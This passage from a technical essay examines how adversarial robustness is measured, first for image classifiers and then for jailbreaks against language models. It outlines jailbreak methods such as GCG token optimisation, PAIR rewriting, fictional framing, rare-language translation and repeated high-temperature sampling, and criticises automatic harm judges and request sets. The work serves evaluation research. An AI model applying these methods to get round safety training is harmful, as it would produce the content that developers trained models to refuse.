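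It's fair to test a defence under a threat model that its inventors never claimed to cover, because a real attacker may not respect their limits, but the summary has to label the result as outside their claims. Otherwise, the defence looks as though it failed at something its inventors had promised. Carlini criticised DEEPSEC for testing defences outside their stated threat models.

A single score can also hide large differences between classes. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varied widely between classes and was especially low for "deer" under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Models with higher overall robustness generally had smaller differences, though some training methods widened them. If a product has to recognise one class above all, the robust accuracy for that class is more useful than the overall score.

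Robust models may have other drawbacks that the score leaves out. In the same study, an ordinary model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 4% on average, compared with 21% for the robust models, mostly because they were underconfident. Rescaling their outputs removed much of the gap, but not all.

### How rankings affect the people who design defences

If a developer trains 20 equally robust versions of a defence, and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best score will on average be almost 0.6 points too high. That is about the gap between first and second place on RobustBench. Submitting the best version is not dishonest, but its score is biased. Choosing the version on one set of images and scoring it on another would remove this bias.

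The same selection favours designs that happen to defeat the standard attack. If AutoAttack works badly on one version, that version gets the highest score and its developers build on it. MeanSparse would rank first if RobustBench ranked models by AutoAttack alone. RobustBench's maintainers invite adaptive attacks to counter this.

RobustBench's "best known" scores depend on somebody looking for stronger attacks. Developers who find one against their own model lower its rank, and rivals who find one do a lot of work for a small correction in a table. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outside evaluations, and Croce and colleagues report that too few people submitted them. RobustBench tests every model with a standard attack, but its "best known" column can still place a model that several experts have attacked below one that nobody has examined closely. Recording who attacked each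 entry, and for how long, would make the comparison fairer.

The entry rules also influence research, because a developer who wants a place on the leaderboard has little reason to work on randomised defences or defences that optimise at test time. Croce and colleagues observed that the best entries were still variants of adversarial training. The restrictions may have contributed to this, although experts had already broken many of the alternatives by hand.

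Finally, ranking by robust accuracy favors large networks. The leading network is very large and was trained with 300 million synthetic images. Some other entries are designed to be compact or to train with little compute, and a developer with limited hardware may be better off with one of those even if it ranks far lower. RobustBench marks models that used extra data and adds notes about special goals, but still sorts them all by robust accuracy.

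## Does the same design work for language models?

A pipeline for language models, like one for image classifiers, takes a model and a set of test cases, runs attacks and reports how often they succeed, but most of the steps in between work differently. The attacks on language models are usually *jailbreaks*, inputs that make a model produce content its developer trained it to refuse.

| | Image classifier | Language model |
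|---|---|---|
| Test case | A picture with a correct label | A request that the model should refuse |
| Limit on the attacker | The largest permitted change | Usually only time, computation or number of attempts |
| Search | Gradients over pixel values | Gradients over words, rewriting by another model, or human writers |
| Output | One label | Text that can differ each time |
| Success | The label is wrong | A judge calls the text harmful |
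| Check on usefulness | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Harmless requests that the model should answer |

The biggest problem with using this design for language models is that it needs a judge. Robust accuracy is an upper bound on a model's true robustness only if every attack success the pipeline counts is real. If the judge mistakes harmless text for harmful text, a language model can look less robust than it is, so its score is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

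### No distance to measure

Attacks on image classifiers limit pixel changes so that the correct label stays the same. As Rando and colleagues point out, jailbreaks need no such limit, because the developer wants no input to make the model give instructions for building explosives, for example. The attacker may therefore write anything, including role-play, long conversations and strings of gibberish. Some threat models also allow the attacker to retrain the model. It would be pointless to study retraining as an attack on an image classifier, since anyone can train a classifier to be wrong.

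Allowing any input also causes a problem, because a user who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it gets harmful output but learns nothing new. Researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such attacks.

Without $\epsilon$, a pipeline can't plot robustness against the size of the change or certify every input within a given distance. It can measure the attacker's effort instead. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes a toolkit of the same name that counts queries, elapsed time and arithmetic operations. The toolkit records the effort of finding a prompt separately from the effort of sampling answers to it, because some attacks use nearly all their effort on finding the prompt and others on sampling.

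Researchers could also invent a limit, for example by letting the attacker add only a fixed number of words in front of each request. Rando and colleagues say the field has largely avoided this option in favour of realistic attackers. They accept that attacks on loosely defined problems are worth publishing when the potential harm is clear, but they think scientific progress needs narrower, formally defined problems.

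### Gradients over tokens

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. A white-box attack can compute a gradient for those numbers but can't follow it in small steps as PGD does, because a small step almost never lands on the numbers for another token. Attacks such as greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) use the gradient only to shortlist token replacements that might help, then run the model on many candidates and keep the best.

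Gradients are a poor guide to which token to swap in, because a gradient describes tiny changes and replacing a token is a large one. Rando and colleagues call searches guided this way extremely inefficient and close to random. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) put GCG's default at 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes per request. That is over 30 times as many passes as AutoAttack makes per picture, usually through a much larger network.

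The loss is also a problem because no formula measures harm. GCG and similar attacks instead raise the probability that the answer begins with a fixed phrase of agreement, but a model can begin that way and then refuse. Beyer and colleagues measured how unlikely models were to begin an answer to a harmless request with the phrase, and found large differences. The phrase was extremely unlikely for several models with extra safety training. A model that would agree in other words is harder to attack this way, so it looks more robust than it is.

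As with image classifiers, attacks tailored to a particular defence have defeated defences that had passed fixed test suites. Even switching to a different attack method can be enough to defeat a defence. R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, also does fairly well against other attacks that try to make it begin its reply with the same phrases, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

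Token attacks need an extra validity check too. A search may find the tokens "rain" and "bow", but if the model's tokenizer always turns "rainbow" into a single token, no user could enter that sequence. Older programs check only the attacker's text, so they miss merges between it and the surrounding text. *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation. In 3,000 runs of GCG with 750,000 candidates, its check caught 2% more impossible sequences than existing filters, and 94% of the runs contained at least one. The check does the same job as testing a surrogate's adversarial examples on the original classifier.

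### From test cases to a summary

HarmBench, published by Mazeika and colleagues in 2024, was an early attempt at a standard procedure. According to *AMT-X* (2026), it covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. Researchers still use its requests and its judge, often separately. *AdversariaLLM* is a more recent pipeline, and an evaluation with it goes roughly as follows:

1. The user chooses a set of harmful requests, such as HarmBench's or the 313 in StrongREJECT, and a set of harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses everything would pass the first set and fail the second.
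2. The software puts each request into the format that the model expects, including any system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).
3. One of twelve attacks searches for a prompt. The software saves the settings, the exact tokens sent to the model at every step and the resources used.
4. The model answers, once or many times. By default, the software tests the attack's prompt at every step of the search, so a success along the way isn't lost.
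5. A judge scores the answers. A companion package, JudgeZoo, provides 13 judges from earlier papers and warns users whose settings differ from the original ones.
6. The user computes the *attack success rate*, normally the share of requests for which at least one answer counts as harmful.

The last step scores each request by its worst-case result, as image pipelines do for each picture. The rate therefore also depends on how many answers the judge evaluates.

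Small errors in steps 2 and 3 can change the result a lot. Llama 2 begins every answer with an invisible space token. When Beyer and colleagues accounted for this token, GCG succeeded on 91% of 100 requests after 250 steps, compared with 63% when they didn't. On the newer Llama 3.1, reasonable choices of message format, token filter and number precision gave success rates from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system prompt lowered the rate to 47%.

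Batching is a problem here too. Standard software pads requests of different lengths so that it can process them together, and this padding can change the answers even when the model makes no random choices. For Llama 3.1, only 19% of batched answers matched those the model gave when it processed requests one at a time. *AdversariaLLM*'s own code raised this to 71%.

The toolkit runs only models with public weights, and it treats any defence as part of the model, so it can't yet test a separate filter. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) runs attacks both with and without added defences. However, Rando and colleagues warn that a defence which screens outputs with a model resembling the judge can score almost perfectly, because the judge also misses the harmful outputs that the filter misses.

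Other toolkits focus on different parts of the work. *OpenRT* (2026) has 37 attack strategies and covers models that accept pictures as well as text. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) uses agents to turn published papers into runnable attacks, and its test program keeps the datasets, procedure and judge constant. In *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), users can add new kinds of harm, attacks and judges as plugins. *AMT-X* criticises two widely available tools, PyRIT and garak, for leaving the verdict to a single generic judge. More toolkits don't by themselves make scores comparable, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) acknowledges that changes in robustness were hard to distinguish from changes in the evaluation in earlier work. *SoK* (2026) compares 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, 20 of which evaluate attacks by success rate alone.

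### One answer or many

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. Beyer and colleagues report that most evaluations avoid this variation by always taking the most probable token. That makes the test repeatable, but real chatbots rarely work that way, so a model that looks safe in the test may give harmful answers fairly often in use.

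When evaluators do sample, they often give one attack far more chances than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which GCG had a success rate of 31% and a rival attack had 89%. GCG got one answer per request. The rival, which changes only the sampling settings, got eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 in total, and a scoring model chose the most promising one. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

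Chouldechova and colleagues then sampled 49 answers per request under every setting. The chance that a single answer succeeded stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is). The chance that at least one of the 49 succeeded rose steadily with temperature. To see how both can be true, write $\theta$ for a request's chance of success on one try. The expected success rate after $N$ tries is

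$$1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\theta)^N\right],$$

averaged over the requests. Suppose two requests in ten always succeed and the other eight never do. The rate is 20% after one try and still 20% after 49. If instead all ten succeed 20% of the time, the rate is again 20% after one try but almost 100% after 49. A higher temperature moves requests away from zero, which barely affects the average but greatly affects the best of many. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this spread of $\theta$ with a beta distribution.

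An attack therefore has to do better than repeating the unaltered request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 at a high temperature, 50 times each, and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, the best one reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is weak evidence that the best jailbreak beats repetition, but the lower-scoring ones may well have been no better than repeating the request.

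Budgets can also reverse a ranking of attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on Vicuna, another small model from 2023. An attack that rewrites the request, allowed up to 25 answers per request, succeeded on 64% of 50 requests. One that wraps the request in a fictional scenario, allowed one answer, succeeded on 32%. When both were allowed at most five answers, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the fictional one rose to 66%. The rewriting attack was also cut from five starting points to one, so the number of answers doesn't explain the whole reversal. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that budgets can change the ranking of models too.

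As with randomised classifiers, the number of tries an evaluation should allow depends on how many times the attacker can query the model. A curve of attack success against the number of tries covers every case and is the closest equivalent for language models to a robustness curve over $\epsilon$.

### Who decides what counts as harmful?

The crudest judge searches the answer for phrases of refusal and counts a success if it finds none. Other judges are classifiers trained on labelled answers, or general chat models with written instructions for grading. Nguyen and colleagues compared one of each kind on three small models, with 50 requests per model:

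| Judge | Success rate, request translated into a rarely used language | Success rate, fictional scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 96.0% | 66.0% |
| Trained classifier | 62.7% | 0% |
| Chat model with grading instructions | 2.7% | 37.3% |

The translation attack was the best of eight according to the first two judges and the worst according to the third, the chat model. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping. The classifier, however, was stricter than the chat model on the fictional answers and rejected all of them. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for most of the answers, so the table shows that the judges disagree but not how often each was right.

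Human labels make it possible to measure a judge's errors. *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that really are harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974 for a trained classifier. Three chat models had similar or higher precision (0.81 to 0.94) but much lower recall (0.06 to 0.65). Given 100 harmful answers mixed with harmless ones, the classifier would flag about 117 answers in total, while the chat model with the lowest recall would flag six or seven.

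Judges also react to tone. Gao found that adding harmless framing around a harmful text changed the chat models' verdicts at least 57% of the time. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 models which of two sources was safer, and apologetic wording alone shifted their preferences by up to 98%. Larger models weren't consistently harder to sway. A developer who trains a model to apologise more could therefore improve its safety score without making it safer.

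*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the largest human check among these studies. Its researchers attacked four models with HarmBench requests and had people label 6,642 of the answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of these harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages printed beside the counts). Labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other automatic judges did little better than guessing.

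That result excludes every answer that the first judge considered safe, including the plain refusals that nearly any judge recognises, so it doesn't mean that judges are right only half the time in ordinary use. If 950 of 1,000 answers are plain refusals, a judge that recognises all of them and guesses on the other 50 is right about 97.5% of the time. But the attack success rate depends on those 50 answers, so a judge with high overall accuracy can still produce a useless score.

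Repeated sampling makes a judge's false alarms much worse, just as repeated tries inflate an attack's success against a randomised classifier. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attack that collects 100 answers per request will appear to succeed on about 63% of requests, even if the model never says anything harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes one comparison in which an attack that samples many slight variations of a request ranked first by the judge's verdicts, but last after the researchers multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision. This correction is rough because it ignores harmful answers that the judge missed. It is also too severe for requests with several flagged answers, since only one of them has to be harmful for the attack to succeed.

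Nguyen and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem when they sent Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered requests 100 times. The model had refused all 50 when asked once. After 100 tries, the success rate was 100% according to the search for refusal phrases, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to the chat model. One researcher's informal reading put it at about 42%, so repetition had exposed real failures, but fewer than half as many as the phrase search, the crudest method, had counted.

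Using several judges is only a partial safeguard against wrong labels. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* labels answers by a majority vote of automatic judges, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Restricting the test to the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%, from a starting figure that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. An accuracy of 70% is still low, and the restriction may exclude the subtler harms that most need testing.

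### Too few requests, and bad ones

The usual sets of harmful requests are much smaller than CIFAR-10's test set. According to Beyer and colleagues, they contain between 100 and 500 requests, and some papers use only 40 or 50 of them. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 58% for the success rate.

Beyer and colleagues found both problems when they reanalyzed OpenAI's 2024 comparison of its model o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two public sets. Judging by the published chart, o1 correctly answered 232 of 250 harmless requests and Claude 222, a difference that chance could explain. On 313 harmful requests, an automatic judge rated 274 of o1's responses safe (88%) and 247 of Claude's (79%), which looks like a clear win for o1. When people checked the responses, they rated 92% of o1's and 90% of Claude's safe, a difference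 that chance could also explain. The judge had underrated both models, but Claude by more. Beyer and colleagues note that OpenAI's larger internal tests did support its conclusion.

They also compared two popular judges on 5.27 million answers from 25 models. The attack success rates measured with the two judges differed by up to about 25 percentage points, depending on the model and the attack.

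More requests won't help if the requests are unsuitable. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 "harmful" requests from the study of 17 jailbreaks, which had reported success rates of 31% to 52% without any attack. One request asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. They considered seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. A model that helpfully answers an acceptable request is counted as jailbroken, which is equivalent to scoring a classifier's correct label as an error.

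Published test requests can also end up in training data. If a developer trains a model to refuse those requests, or very similar ones, the model's score will overstate its general robustness.

### Comparing versions of one model

A developer may only need to know whether a new version of a model is less robust than the old one, not how robust it truly is. Software engineers call this kind of check a regression test. Many of the faults described above partly cancel in such a test, because if both versions face the same requests, attacks, budgets and judge, an unsuitable request or a weak attack affects both scores. Beyer and colleagues are critical of current practice, but they concede that small test sets can reveal large effects with few resources and that automatic judges are the only practical option at scale. They also observe that other areas of machine learning have advanced with flawed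 measures.

The judge's errors cancel only if they are the same for both versions. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected score as

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless answers it flags. Suppose $\alpha$ is 50% for both versions. If the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the old version's answers, the score is 46%. If the figures are 90% and 30% on the new version's answers, the score is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each version, yet the new one appears 14 points worse. A new version often has a new writing style, so this could easily happen. Reversing the two versions would hide a real decline of the same size.

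The remedy takes fairly little work. Beyer and colleagues suggest that people check about 100 answers whenever a model, attack or defence is new, and a developer could do this for each version. With so few answers, the estimate of the judge's precision can be off by up to 10 points, so the check can catch only a large shift. Running the old version twice would show how much the score moves through sampling alone.

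A regression test is more trustworthy when it shows a drop in robustness than when it shows no change. If the new version answers requests that the old one refused, someone can read the answers and check whether they are harmful. An unchanged score may mean only that the stored attacks were fitted to the old version, so the developer should also rerun the attack searches against the new one. A regression test also mostly measures average robustness. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may well be harder to break on average, but they see little improvement against the strongest attacks.

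Outside testers have a harder time than the developer because many models are available only through a provider's servers, and providers change them without notice. If the success rate falls from one month to the next, outside testers can't tell whether the provider retrained the model, added a filter or blocked the particular prompts in the test.
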